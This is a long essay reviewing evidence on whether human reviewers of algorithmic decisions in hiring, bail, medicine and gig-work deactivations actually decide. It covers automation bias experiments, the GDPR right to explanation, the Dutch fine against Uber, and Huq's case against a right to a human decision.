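Lane, Boussioux and colleagues (2025), in *The Narrative AI Advantage?*, ran a field experiment with MIT Solve, an organisation that supports ventures tackling social problems. In the experiment, 228 evaluators made 3,002 decisions about which of 48 early-stage innovations should go forward. Some worked alone, some saw a recommendation from generative AI, and some saw the recommendation with written reasons. Evaluators with AI were 19% more likely to agree with its recommendation than those who worked alone, particularly when it recommended rejection.

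The written reasons increased this reliance. Evaluators seem to have taken the text's persuasiveness and its consistency across criteria as signs that the recommendation was sound. Language models can produce persuasive and consistent text even when they are wrong.

But both groups with AI also screened better than the evaluators who worked alone, so much of their extra agreement with the AI must have been agreement with good advice. They did better partly because they changed their minds to follow that advice. This makes it difficult to treat deference as a failure in itself, and equally difficult for an organisation to call these decisions human.

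### Ignoring good advice

*Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2024), from the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, reports both failures in a single experiment. The researchers recruited 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany. Each chose one applicant from each of 12 pairs to hire or lend to. The applicants were real people who had earlier added up numbers against the clock and decided how much borrowed money to pay back. The professionals earned more if they picked people who had added well or repaid a lot.

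About a third of the professionals decided alone. Another third had advice from a "fair" system that ignored gender and nationality. The rest had advice from a "generic" system that used both and strongly favoured men and, to a lesser extent, Germans. The researchers told this last group that relying on the system might lead them to discriminate.

The professionals largely disregarded the advice. Even when a system graded one applicant well above the other, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time, little better than chance. Most would have earned significantly more by following either system every time. Those who received advice earned no more than those who received none.

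Yet the advice changed who got chosen. Professionals who decided alone tended to favour women. With the fair system this preference disappeared, and the generic system led them to discriminate against women and Italians. The professionals followed the generic system as readily as the fair one, despite the warning.

Gaudeul and colleagues conclude that they observed algorithm aversion rather than automation bias. That describes the professionals' earnings better than their treatment of women. The professionals distrusted the system enough to lose most of the benefit of its accuracy, but its bias still affected their decisions.

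The professionals had some excuse. The systems judged people partly by age and income, and few recruiters would expect these to predict how fast someone adds. In later interviews, participants said they were better than a machine at judging an applicant's particular situation and softer qualities, but the experiment gave them almost no information about either. They also asked for clearer guidance on when to override, and said they put their company's interests ahead of their own idea of fairness when the two conflicted.

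Judges have more information and independence than most reviewers, and they often depart from the risk scores they receive. In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023) estimated that 90% of the American bail judges they studied did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it. Most of those judges' overrides were no better than random. The other 10% beat the algorithm on accuracy and fairness. They seem to have made more use of relevant facts that the algorithm lacked and reacted less to striking recent events.

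On premise 3, the judges did decide, since they considered the advice and rejected it, as a court like Wisconsin's in the *Loomis* case hopes judges will. But most of them would have made better decisions if they had followed the advice more often.

A judge's accuracy is hard to measure because a court learns whether a released defendant stays out of trouble but never learns what a detained one would have done. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (2024) partly addresses this problem by randomly choosing the cases in which a judge sees an AI recommendation. The researchers applied this method to their own trial of a pretrial risk tool. The tool's recommendations did not make the judge's cash bail decisions more accurate, and replacing the judge with the tool would have made them worse.

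The two studies' findings differ on whether a court should trust the algorithm or the judge. That may be because the tools differed or because some judges decide better than others. If only one judge in ten should be trusted over the algorithm, a law that gives every judge the same power to override it will work well in some courtrooms and badly in others.

### Knee scans and a hundred other experiments

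Another medical experiment shows what review can achieve in better conditions. Forty clinicians from 20 hospitals each checked the same 200 knee scans for a torn ligament, once with AI advice and once without. The two rounds were at least two weeks apart, and their order was random. This produced 8,000 pairs of diagnoses, which show how the advice changed the clinicians' judgments.

Clinicians alone were right 87.2% of the time, the AI system alone about 90.9%, and clinicians with AI advice 96.4%. In terms of the earlier calculation, the system was right in 909 of 1,000 cases. The clinicians corrected about 61 of its 91 errors and wrongly overturned only about six of its correct diagnoses, which left 964 right.

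The clinicians still showed automation bias. In 132 of the 8,000 pairs, a clinician who had made the correct diagnosis without the AI system followed it to a wrong one. These cases made up 45.5% of the 290 mistakes clinicians made with AI, although they had made roughly 1,000 mistakes without it. The researchers interviewed 20 of the clinicians, and all of them denied that the system had misled them. People who cannot tell when a system has influenced them cannot reliably say whether they really decided, which matters if a regulator or a court has to rely on their word.

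The clinicians may have done so well because they and the system mostly made different mistakes. They could also see the whole scan and how confident the system was, and they had only one question to answer. This was a laboratory study, so they had no patients waiting.

Most combinations of people and AI do not work this well. In *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) pooled the results of 106 experiments and found that, on average, people and AI together performed worse than the better of the two alone. The losses came in decision-making tasks, while tasks that involved creating something, such as a text or an image, tended to show gains. Combining the two also tended to improve results when the human alone was better than the AI, and to worsen them when the AI alone was better.

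The knee specialists fit this pattern, but the clinicians from outside sports medicine do not. The specialists were right 96.5% of the time alone, well above the system, and advice raised that to 98.2%. The other clinicians were right only 79% of the time alone but 95.5% with advice, which was better than the system itself.

Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026), in *Humanwashing*, infer from the meta-analysis that better models may lead to poorer outcomes. This is possible, as the table above shows, but the meta-analysis does not establish it. Suppose a person gets 85 cases out of 100 right, a system gets 80, and the two together get 88. The employer then buys a system that gets 95 right, and together with the person it gets 92. The combination now makes four more correct decisions than before, even though it has gone from three cases above the better of the two working alone to three below.

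The same meta-analysis found that people with AI generally did better than people without it. This is fairly good support for employers that give a recruiter AI advice, but weaker support for legislators who add a recruiter to a system that performs better alone. Most of the pooled experiments predate the widespread use of language models, but the MIT Solve experiment, which used one, also found that people with advice tended to do better than people without it.

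### Staff who noticed the errors

The best evidence for premise 3 comes from a period when a technical fault caused the software that Allegheny County's child welfare staff use to show some wrong risk scores. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) compares the staff's decisions with both the scores they saw and the scores they should have seen.

The staff were less likely to follow a recommendation based on a wrong score, even when they needed a supervisor's approval to override it. The decisions concerned real families, and nobody had planted the errors as a test or warned the staff to look for them. The staff missed some errors, but they clearly did more than approve whatever the system recommended.

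One likely reason Allegheny's staff did better than the radiologists, who also had the evidence in front of them, is that the errors were easier to notice. A fault in the data can produce a score that contradicts plain facts, such as a low score for a family with a long record of serious reports, while a mammogram rated one category too low is harder to spot. Allegheny's staff also heard what the caller had said, which the software did not use, and many of them had made these decisions before the county introduced the score.

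People can also defer selectively. *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making* (Alon-Barkat and Busuioc, 2023) reports three experiments in the Netherlands. Participants were no more likely to follow a prediction from an algorithm than the same prediction from a human expert, which counts against a general automation bias. But in the second experiment, they were more likely to follow advice that matched stereotypes about a group, whether it came from the algorithm or the human expert.

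The third experiment, with civil servants, found no such selectivity. It took place shortly after the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which the authorities relied on a discriminatory algorithm. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc suggest that the scandal made officials more alert. If so, reviewers can learn to resist a biased system, but governments would need a way to teach them that doesn't depend on a scandal.

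A recruiter's average correction rate can look acceptable even if they defer to the system more for some groups than for others. Suppose 50 of the system's 100 errors harm candidates from one ethnic group and 50 harm candidates from another. A recruiter who corrects 30 of the first and 10 of the second fixes 40% of errors overall, the same as in the original case, but the second group gets only a third as much protection as the first. Gaudeul and colleagues tested a related worry, that AI advice lets people act more on their own prejudices. They found that personal preferences affected choices about as much with AI as without it, which is mildly reassuring.

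A reviewer also has to feel safe disagreeing with the system. The European Data Protection Supervisor, which oversees data protection in the EU's institutions, points out in *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) that people may avoid overriding a system because they fear the consequences if it later proves right. This fear is rational in many offices, because a recruiter can blame the software for a bad recommendation she followed but not for a good one she rejected.

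Feedback probably matters as well. Allegheny's staff may see the same family again, and a doctor may learn from surgery whether a ligament was torn. But a recruiter almost never finds out how the people she rejected would have done. The participants Gaudeul and colleagues interviewed complained that they could not judge their own performance or the system's without such feedback.

The graduate recruiter lacks most of these advantages. She reads the same application the software has processed, usually in a hurry, and learns nothing afterwards about the 900 people she turned away. The Allegheny results give good reason to think that reviewers can catch errors, but little reason to expect that she will.

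### What training and warnings achieve

*Rethinking Cognitive Bias in Human–AI Cognitive Systems*, an October 2026 survey of earlier reviews, found that those reviews mostly recommend remedies and rarely assess whether they work. Individual experiments have tested some of these remedies, with mixed results.

Policymakers support training more than any other option, and there is modest evidence that it works. In the hiring experiment by Wilson, Sim and colleagues, some participants took an implicit association test before screening CVs. The test measures how quickly people link racial groups with high or low status, and employers often use similar ones in courses on unconscious bias. Participants who took the test first were up to 13% more likely to choose candidates who did not fit the stereotype for the job. This is encouraging, but they screened the CVs in the same session, and recruiters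 may have forgotten a course by the time they screen applications months later.

Warnings look weaker. Before the knee experiment, the researchers showed clinicians examples of correct and incorrect AI diagnoses and told them not to rely on the system when its confidence was low, which the screen marked with a colour. The system still misled clinicians most often in low-confidence cases, and in some of these cases they did worse with its advice than without it. The Joint Research Centre's direct warning also did not stop its discriminatory system from influencing bankers and recruiters.

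### Explanations

Many laws and guidelines assume that reviewers will spot a system's mistakes if its predictions come with explanations. AuntMinnie's *AI imaging bias reduces diagnostic accuracy* describes how Jabbour and co-authors tested this assumption by giving clinicians in 13 US states nine written cases of hospital patients with acute respiratory failure. Advice from a deliberately biased system lowered the clinicians' accuracy by more than 11 percentage points. When the system also showed which parts of an image had led to its prediction, their accuracy still fell by about nine percentage points.

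In the MIT Solve experiment, written reasons made evaluators rely on the advice more. Some researchers had already proposed that a system should only list the evidence for and against each option, without recommending one. *An Empirical Examination of the Evaluative AI Framework* (2024) reports a preregistered experiment with five groups, in which people judged others' incomes from personal characteristics, alone or with different forms of AI support. Participants made little use of the lists of evidence, which did not significantly improve their decisions.

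An explanation can help a reviewer only if it contains something she can check. If the stated reason for marking a graduate down is a two-year gap in employment, the recruiter can look at the CV and find that the graduate was caring for a parent. If the stated reason is that the application "lacks strategic focus", she can agree or disagree, but she has no fact to check.

### Withholding advice

An organisation could hide the system's advice in cases where it is likely to do more harm than good. The knee researchers estimated that hiding it for the 16 scans out of 200 on which it most often misled clinicians would have prevented about 42% of the errors they made by following it. Only 3% of the cases in which the system corrected clinicians would have been lost. Total mistakes would have fallen from 290 to 265.

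These figures probably overstate the benefit, because the researchers used the same data to choose the scans and to estimate the benefit. They also assumed that clinicians would have given the same answers as in the round without AI, and did not run a third round to check.

In *Auditor models to suppress poor artificial intelligence predictions*, a simulation study from January 2026, withholding advice helped when the human was more accurate than the system, but showing all of it was better when the system was more accurate. An employer would have to know whether the human or the system is more accurate at the task in question, and employers who know this probably have the least need to withhold advice.

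### Deciding first

A reviewer who records her own view before seeing the system's output cannot simply adopt that output. In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tested this arrangement and two others, in which people had to wait for the advice or ask for it. Together, these designs reduced reliance on wrong advice more than explanations did. Participants liked them least, however, and they helped mainly people who enjoy thinking hard, so they may do the least for those who most need help.

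In the graduate scheme this method would take the full 83 hours, unless the recruiter used it only for a sample. Her reluctance to change a decision she has recorded could also do harm. Suppose deciding first raises the share of errors she fixes from 40% to 50%, but also raises the share of correct recommendations she wrongly overturns from 5% to 7%. She then fixes 50 cases and wrongly overturns 63, which leaves 887 correct decisions instead of 895, even though her automation bias has fallen.

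### More time

The case for limiting workloads rests mostly on indirect evidence. *Check the box!* (2023), a study of AI tools that preselect job candidates, found that decision quality depended on how thoroughly people verified the system's output. It also concluded that employers need to look at both how the work is organised and how the software is designed.

Recruiters might not use extra time to verify the system's output. In the knee experiment, where nobody hurried them, clinicians spent an average of 14 seconds on a scan without AI and nine with it. Those from outside sports medicine cut their time almost in half, from 16 seconds to nine, and were also the most easily misled by the system. A limit on caseloads makes careful review possible, but a reviewer who trusts the system may finish early.

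### Testing reviewers directly

Since the results vary so much between settings, an employer would benefit from testing its own recruiters. It could take 500 past applications for which a panel has agreed on the right decision, make the system's recommendation wrong in 100 of them, and count how many wrong recommendations a recruiter corrects and how many right ones she wrongly overrides. At five minutes per application, this would take about 42 hours of her time, plus the panel's.

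The test would easily identify a recruiter who approves everything unread, because she would fix none of the 100 errors. It would be much less useful for judging the recruiter in the original case. Suppose she fixed 40% of the errors, with a margin of error of roughly ten percentage points, and spoiled 5% of the correct recommendations, with a margin of roughly two. Over 1,000 ordinary cases, her review could result in anywhere from about 26 fewer correct decisions to 16 more. She might also be more alert than usual during the test, since one recommendation in five would be wrong instead of one in ten.

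## Whether breaches are found and punished

The fourth premise of the argument for regulation is that regulators or courts find breaches and that the penalties are large enough to deter them. That depends partly on who can test recruiters. An employer can test its own by planting errors in old files, but a rejected candidate cannot, and a regulator can do so only after choosing to investigate that employer.

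### Two identical signatures

Suppose a candidate rejected from the graduate scheme complains because she suspects that nobody read her application. The employer produces a record with the recruiter's name, a date and the word "rejected". The record would look the same whether the recruiter spent five minutes on her application or never opened it. The employer also holds any evidence that could settle the question, such as the software's activity log, if it kept one.

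| Record | What it can reveal | How it can mislead | How an employer could stage it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time per case | Approvals too fast for anyone to have read the files | An experienced recruiter needs little time for an obvious case | Software that holds back the "approve" button for a minute |
| Override rate | A reviewer who never disagrees | An accurate system gives her little to disagree with | A quota of harmless overrides close to the cutoff |
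| Written reasons | Facts that the system's output did not contain | A careful but busy reviewer may write only "agree" | A language model that drafts a different reason for each file |
| Files opened | Applications that nobody looked at | A reviewer may open a file without reading it | A script that opens every file in turn |

These records can disprove a review more easily than prove one. If the log shows that the recruiter approved 900 rejections in ten minutes, she had two-thirds of a second for each and cannot have read them. If it shows that she took 75 hours, she may have read them or may have been doing something else. A regulator with the log can therefore catch an employer that doesn't try to hide the lack of review, but may miss one that makes unread applications look reviewed.

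A long run of agreement is more informative if the regulator knows how often a careful reviewer would disagree. Suppose a recruiter accepts the system's recommendation 200 times in a row. If careful recruiters disagree with the system in 2% of cases, and the cases are independent, a careful recruiter would have only a 1.8% chance of such a run. If they disagree in 0.2% of cases, the chance is 67%, and the regulator can learn almost nothing from the run.

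Written reasons used to be better evidence that someone had read the applications, because inventing 900 of them took nearly as long as reading the files. Now a language model can write them in minutes and mention a real detail from each application. Evidence that the employer does not control is harder to fake. For example, if an employer claims that a recruiter called a candidate about a gap in her employment before rejecting her, the candidate knows whether the call took place.

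### The right to an explanation

A person subject to a solely automated decision can also ask the organisation how it reached that decision. The GDPR gives them a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved". In February 2025, the Court of Justice explained what this means in a case about the credit assessment company Dun & Bradstreet Austria.

A mobile phone operator refused a customer, whom the judgment calls CK, a contract worth €10 a month because its automated assessment rated her credit standing as too low. When she asked for an explanation, the company sent her information, including a score, that showed very good credit standing. According to the judgment, reproduced by the free legal database BAILII, the Vienna court handling her case saw clear indications that this information was false.

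CK's case shows that a false explanation can be worse than none, because someone who believes it will look for the fault in the wrong place. The Vienna court appointed an expert to work out what information she would need. The expert's list included her data, the formula, the value she had received for each factor, and the ranges within which different data produced the same value. The expert also wanted a list of scores the company had calculated by the same rule in the six months before and after hers, so that CK could check the answer.

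The Court of Justice of the European Union did not simply adopt this list. According to its press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), a company must describe the procedure and principles it actually applied, so that the person assessed can understand which of her data it used and how. Handing over the algorithm is not enough, because few people could make sense of it. Telling her how different data would have changed the result might be more useful.

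A company that believes a full answer would reveal trade secrets or other people's data must give the disputed information to a regulator or court, which decides how much the person may see. This is probably the most useful part of the ruling for proving a breach, because a company that calls its method a trade secret, as SCHUFA did, now has to let someone independent look at it.

An explanation can also expose a problem that nobody suspected. PPC Land's *Dutch DPA opens consultation on explaining automated decisions to individuals* (2026) describes a Finnish case in which a lender automatically refused a man a loan. When he asked why, he discovered that he would have got the loan if he had been a woman or a native Swedish speaker.

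The Dutch data protection authority cites that case in its April 2026 draft guidance on explanations, which ranks models by how easily an organisation can explain them. A formula that prices a house at €100,000 plus €5,000 per square metre is among the easiest, because anyone can see what an extra metre adds. For more complex models, an organisation can estimate how much each factor contributed, or show what changes to the inputs would have changed the result. But the draft cites a study which found that none of these techniques yet explains a decision completely enough for the person affected to check it.

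The authority knows of no adequate technique for explaining the decisions of the most opaque models. It also rejects asking a language model to explain itself, because the explanation can justify an answer without describing how the model reached it. For example, a model might give the square root of nine as three and add that three times three is nine. An organisation that wants to automate decisions with an opaque model must therefore establish beforehand whether it will be able to explain them. On a strict reading, a Dutch employer could not let such a model reject graduates automatically.

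The Dutch data protection authority's draft guidelines cover only fully automated decisions, according to Hogan Lovells' *Dutch DPA draft guidelines on the right to explanation in ADM* (2026), so an employer could still let a model advise a recruiter. A strict duty to explain automated decisions therefore gives employers one more reason to have a person sign off on them. The authority took comments until 26 May and, according to its notice for a privacy conference, CPDP's *The Right to an Explanation in Automated Decision Making*, planned to publish the guidance later in the year.

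The Amsterdam Court of Appeal also limited this right to solely automated decisions in its 2023 rulings on Uber and Ola. Metikoš (2023), in *Leg het me nog één keer uit* ("Explain it to me one more time"), criticises this reading because an algorithm can play a crucial part in a decision that a human formally makes. He prefers the approach of Austria's regulator, which in 2020 granted a request for information about a decision that was not fully automated.

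Under the narrow reading, the rejected graduate must show that the decision was automated before she can demand the explanation that might help her show it. Article 86 of the AI Act partly solves this by giving people a right to an explanation of a high-risk system's role in certain decisions, even when a human made them. But even a good explanation of the score would not reveal whether the recruiter read the file.

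### People who never learn about the system

The Court of Justice said the main purpose of an explanation is to help people state their view and contest the decision. But when the Dutch authority surveyed 1,480 residents, it found that nearly two in five were unaware of their right to human intervention in automated decisions.

People who know about the right must also recognise when to use it. A driver whose app stops working knows at once that something is wrong and can ask other drivers whether the same thing happened to them, but a rejected graduate receives the same email whether a person or a system turned her down. She has probably never met the other 899.

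Suppose 60% of the rejected graduates know their rights, a fifth of those suspect a system was involved, and a tenth of those who suspect it complain. The employer would receive about 11 complaints, each of which would look like an isolated complaint from a disappointed applicant. A required advance notice like Colorado's would help more graduates suspect a system, but someone would still have to collect the complaints to see a pattern.

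### The Uber fine

French Uber drivers had help from the Ligue des droits de l'Homme, a French human rights organisation. In 2020 it complained to the French data protection authority, the CNIL, on behalf of drivers who had reported problems to it. The number of drivers eventually reached 171. The case passed to the Dutch authority because Uber has its European headquarters in the Netherlands.

On 21 August 2026 the Dutch authority announced that it had fined Uber €824,990,000, which Reuters' *Exclusive-Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions* describes as the second-largest penalty yet under the GDPR. The authority found that between 2018 and 2022 Uber's software had blocked drivers temporarily for suspected fraud, and temporarily or permanently for poor customer ratings. CNIL's *Automated decisions* (2026) attributes the finding to "the complete absence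 of human intervention" in these decisions. The Dutch authority also found that Uber had not told drivers enough about the automation.

The Dutch regulator's €825 million fine against Uber for automatically blocking drivers is strong evidence that regulators can find and punish a breach. The fine equals about 1.85% of Uber's worldwide turnover in 2025, according to PPC Land's *Dutch regulator fines Uber 825 million euros over automated driver blocking* (2026), and the legal maximum is 4%. The same complaint had already led to Dutch fines of €10 million in 2023, over information for drivers, and €290 million in 2024, over transfers of their data to the United States. The regulator says Uber has stopped the automatic deactivations.

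The case also took six years and needed a lot of outside expertise. PersonalData.io, a Swiss digital rights group, helped the drivers seek data about the decisions, and the investigation grew out of that work. The conduct ended about four years before the fine, so many of the drivers had probably found other work or got their accounts back by then.

Uber has appealed, so the fine is not final. The company told Reuters that suspensions for suspected fraud were usually brief and that it never permanently deactivated those accounts without human review. It also denies ever automating permanent deactivations for low ratings. It calls the fine disproportionate, partly because it deactivated only 126 drivers in Europe over low ratings in 2021. That figure leaves out other years and temporary suspensions, but if the courts accept Uber's account of the permanent deactivations, they may reduce the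 fine considerably.

### If someone had approved each deactivation

Amsterdam courts considered a similar question in the earlier case about Uber's risk team, which concerned four other drivers. Uber said it deactivated a driver only if two team members agreed. In March 2021 the lower court accepted this as human intervention, according to WageIndicator's *UBER BV / Uber drivers (deactivation of drivers' accounts)*, but in April 2023 the appeal court did not.

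BDK Advokati's *Uber judgment*, a commentary by a Serbian law firm, says that Uber's internal rules told staff to consider facts beyond the software's findings. But Uber did not explain how its staff had influenced these decisions, and the appeal court saw no sign that anyone had contacted three of the drivers. WageIndicator's *Uber / Drivers* adds that the court had no examples or figures for cases where staff talked to a blocked driver before deciding whether to deactivate the account permanently.

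The fourth driver lost because nobody disputed that Uber had interviewed him in person before it deactivated his account, and the court thought this made real human intervention plausible enough. The interview was better evidence than the two signatures and written procedure that had failed to persuade the court, because the driver knew whether it had happened, whereas only Uber knew what its staff had done at their desks. Companies could respond by having someone with no intention of changing the outcome make a short scripted call before every deactivation.

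If someone had approved each of the French deactivations, the Dutch authority could probably still have fined Uber, but it would have been harder. The authority had already written in draft guidance from 2025 that reviewers must have real power to overrule the system and must use it when warranted. Lawyers discussing the fine in the National Law Review also think routine approval is unlikely to be enough. But the authority would have had to find out what staff did before approving deactivations over a four-year period. It would also have faced the defence that a court accepted in 2021.

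The fine does not test that defence because, by the CNIL's account, the finding on fraud covers only temporary deactivations, and Uber says that people reviewed the permanent ones. The fine is therefore good evidence that regulators can punish openly automated decisions. The 2023 judgment is better evidence on rubber-stamping because the court made Uber show what its staff had done, which is the fairest way to handle proof when one side holds all the records.

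Even that victory had a modest effect at first. In October 2023 a court found that Uber had still not given two of the drivers the explanation it owed them. The penalty was €4,000 a day, according to WageIndicator's *Uber ordered to pay €584,000 in penalties* (2023), so the €584,000 total covers 146 days of delay. That amount equals about seven minutes of Uber's 2025 turnover.

### When it pays to skip the review

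California's SB 947, the law on discipline and dismissals, has much lighter penalties than the GDPR. According to the National Law Review, workers cannot sue under the law for their own losses, such as lost wages or emotional distress. The Labor Commissioner and government prosecutors have the main power to enforce it. Workers can also sue on the state's behalf under the Private Attorneys General Act, for civil penalties of $500 per violation. The law has an exception for gig workers, so it might not protect people in the French drivers' position.

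Suppose a real review of a dismissal costs an employer $120, perhaps two hours of a manager's time. If *p* is the chance that the employer has to pay the penalty, skipping the review costs $500 × *p* on average. The review is the cheaper choice only if:

$500 × *p* > $120, or *p* > 24%

An employer that cared only about this sum would therefore skip the review unless the state caught and penalised nearly one breach in four. It could do even better by paying a manager to sign without reading. For example, the signature might cost $2 of his time and cut the chance of a penalty from 30% to 5%, because the breach would be much harder to prove.

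| What the employer does | Cost of the work | Average penalty | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dismisses automatically, with no human | $0 | $150 | $150 |
| Has a manager approve without checking | $2 | $25 | $27 |
| Has a manager review properly | $120 | $0 | $120 |

In this example the penalty is large enough to deter open automation, but it pushes the employer towards rubber-stamping rather than a real review. At a 5% chance of detection, a real review would be the cheapest option only if the penalty exceeded $2,360.

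Nobody knows the chance of detection, but European figures suggest it could be far below 24%. PPC Land reports that the Dutch authority imposed fines in 0.03% of its cases between 2018 and 2023. Many of those cases may have involved no breach, and many breaches never become cases, so 0.03% is not the chance that a breach leads to a fine. If that chance were 0.03%, a $120 review would be worth paying for only if the penalty exceeded $400,000.

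The calculation leaves out several costs that may be larger than the penalty. The National Law Review also lists punitive damages, injunctions and legal fees among the possible remedies. If an employer that lost a case over one dismissal had to pay $20,000 in legal fees as well as the $500, the break-even chance of detection would fall from 24% to about 0.6%. An injunction could stop the employer from using the system until it introduced proper reviews. Bad publicity might put off applicants and customers, and an unreviewed dismissal could lead to claims under other laws, including those against discrimination. A review may also pay for itself by preventing the employer from dismissing a good employee by mistake.

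However, an employer pays these costs only if someone brings a case. A worker who has lost her job has little to gain from suing if the law does not let her recover her wages, though a lawyer might take the case for the fees. A federal bill, the No Robot Bosses Act, would let workers claim their actual losses or up to $20,000 per violation, and up to $40,000 for wilful or repeated violations. A $20,000 award, with no legal fees included, would lower the break-even chance to 0.6% and give workers a reason to sue. According to the National Law Review, the bill is unlikely to advance. The GDPR already gives people a right to compensation, and PersonalData.io is preparing a class action against Uber on behalf of the drivers.

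Fines deter less when companies can appeal and delay them. According to a May 2026 analysis cited by PPC Land, courts had annulled or companies were challenging close to 40% of the €7.1 billion in GDPR fines announced so far. Uber is still contesting three of its four Dutch fines. A company that expects to pay years later, and perhaps pay less, will give the announced amount less weight when deciding how many reviewers to employ.

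The federal court order issued in April 2026, a month before the governor signed the present Act, still restricts enforcement in Colorado. Employers will have to give candidates notices and reviews from 1 January, but an employer that ignores these duties may face no immediate action. It would still have a reason to comply if it expected the order to end and the state to pursue earlier breaches, but it might prefer to wait if it expected the legislature to rewrite the law again.

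Regulators could detect more breaches without waiting for complaints by inspecting employers at random and testing their reviewers with planted errors. If California inspected 2% of employers a year and each inspection uncovered every unreviewed dismissal from that year, a penalty above $6,000 per dismissal would make a $120 review cheaper, on average, than skipping it. Having reviewers sign decisions without reading them would give employers little protection against such an inspection.

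## What a human decision is meant to protect

Even if inspectors caught every employer that left applications unread, the law would ensure only that people made the decisions. The argument for regulation also needs its fifth premise, that a real human decision achieves the rule's purpose. Legislators seldom state that purpose exactly, but most of their reasons fit four aims: fewer errors, attention to the individual case, someone who has to answer for the result, and respect for the person judged.

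A rejected graduate could complain that she was one of the best candidates, that nobody noticed what was unusual about her application, that nobody can defend or reverse the rejection, or that the employer treated her as data rather than as a person. An employer can avoid one of these complaints and still face another.

| What the employer does | Fewer errors | Attention to the case | Someone to answer | Respect |
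|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lets a very accurate system reject people, with no human contact | Yes | No | No | Doubtful |
| Has a recruiter read every file, although she makes more mistakes than the system | No | Yes | Only if she gives reasons | Partly |
| Has a director who reads no files defend each rejection and pay for mistakes | Not directly | No | Yes | Doubtful |
| Has a recruiter phone everyone and listen, with no power to change the result | No | No | No | On the surface |

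Being accountable for a decision requires more than sending a letter of explanation, because a chatbot can now write that letter. AUSPUBLAW's *Reason Giving Without Reasoners* (2025) therefore argues that in many cases a human should have to state the reasons in response to the applicant's arguments.

The aims can also conflict. In 2018, under pressure from residents, Flint, Michigan, stopped using a machine-learning tool that was very good at finding defective water pipes. The city went back to human decisions and found defective pipes much less often. The legal scholar Aziz Huq uses this case in *A Right to a Human Decision* (2020) to introduce the fullest argument against the fifth premise.

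### Huq's argument

Huq considers decisions about individuals, such as those on bail and welfare, that governments make in large numbers and with plenty of past data. His argument has five steps.

1. People design every system, choose its training data and maintain it, so no decision is wholly the machine's. A right to a human decision must therefore mean that a person considers the case after the system has classified someone.
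2. Such a right needs a justification. It might make decisions more accurate, let people take part and give their reasons, make the state reason properly about each individual, or prevent wider harm to society.
3. None of these justifies a general right.
4. Machines should still stay out of decisions where there is nothing suitable to predict, and out of those that need moral judgement.
5. Where machines are suitable, people should instead have a right to a "well-calibrated machine decision".

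Most of the dispute is about the third step. Huq argues that machines usually predict more accurately than people and that human overrides tend to add errors. Even a discerning reviewer can add errors if the system is good enough. He also cites the US federal sentencing guidelines, which he treats as a simple algorithm. After the Supreme Court let judges depart from them in 2005, differences between judges almost doubled in some places, and some studies found wider racial gaps. This is weaker evidence than it looks because there is no correct sentence to measure errors against. Some of the new differences could reflect closer attention to each defendant, though Huq doubts it.

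The hardest case for Huq is Catherine Taylor, an Arkansas woman who lost federal housing assistance because an automated background check flagged her by mistake. One conscientious official investigated and found the error. Huq replies that people who were rightly refused also appeal. Suppose a system wrongly refuses 20 applicants and rightly refuses 200. Ten of the 20 appeal, and an official reinstates nine. Sixty of the 200 also appeal, and the official wrongly approves 12 of them. The number of errors rises from 20 to 23, and the 12 may take homes that other people needed. Psyche's *What should you do when a machine's decision does you wrong?* makes the same point about school grades, where wealthy parents might be the most likely to contest low marks that were correct.

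Huq would rather correct the data that caused the system's error. He adds that one mistake does not prove a wrong, since criminal courts accept that they will convict some innocent people. But those courts also let convicted people appeal. Better data would help later applicants, but Taylor would still need somewhere to live. Huq shows that appeals have drawbacks, and an office could reduce these by checking the evidence more carefully on appeal.

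Huq is also sceptical about the need for individual attention. Governments require seat belts and vaccinations based on evidence about whole populations, so he sees no general objection to using such evidence for predictions in bail decisions. He makes an exception for blame. If a court punished someone because most people like her were guilty, the punishment would not deter anyone, because she would have received it whatever she did. Huq thinks this exception matters little because governments mostly use machine learning to predict. However, flagging a welfare claimant or an Uber driver for fraud is a judgment about what that person has already done, so his exception may cover some of the most damaging uses of machine learning.

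Huq accepts that these systems can cause wider harm by giving governments and large companies more power over people. He doubts that individuals could correct this by each asking for a human decision.

His alternative would require, at a minimum, sound training data and performance that meets the industry's usual standards. He leaves open what else due process, privacy and equality would require. The Regulatory Review's *A Right to a Better Decision* describes his proposal more broadly, as a right to better decisions from either humans or machines.

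A legislator who borrowed Huq's phrase would have to define "calibrated". In statistics, a risk score is calibrated if, for example, 20% of the people who score 20% have the bad outcome it predicts. If a fifth of all graduates do badly in the job, a system that gives every applicant a score of 20% is perfectly calibrated but useless. Huq clearly means more than this. An applicant also could not check calibration from her own case.

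### Whether a machine can consider an individual

In *Human Judgment in algorithmic loops*, Binns (2022) defends individual justice, the aim that Huq treats most sceptically. Binns defines it as assessing each case on its own merits, without comparing it to earlier cases or generalising from them. He argues that only human judgement can meaningfully serve this aim.

A statistical model gives the same output for any two people with the same recorded features. Adding features puts people into smaller groups, but the model's prediction for each person is still based on what happened to others. Suppose an applicant's marks fell in the year she had cancer treatment, and the form has no field for illness. The model can't distinguish her from someone whose marks fell because he stopped studying, but a recruiter can read her covering letter or ask her what happened.

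Geddes (2022) similarly argues in *The Death of the Legal Subject* that predictive algorithms in the courts are incompatible with the law's commitment to individualised justice. Solove and Matsumi (2024) add that automated decisions rely too heavily on what can be counted, which changes the nature of the decision. They concede that humans often review an algorithm's output badly.

The obvious objection is that people generalise too. The recruiter knows that cancer treatment affects marks because she has heard about other patients. *Do Judges Behave Like Algorithms?* (Manchanda, Chen and colleagues, 2026) examines more than 22,000 bail decisions by 21 magistrates in Harris County, Texas. The magistrates chose between cash bail and a personal bond, which requires no money up front. The researchers set aside the cases that no simple model could explain. In the remaining cases, a short series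 of questions about matters such as age and earlier warrants reproduced at least 85% of decisions for 17 of the 21 magistrates.

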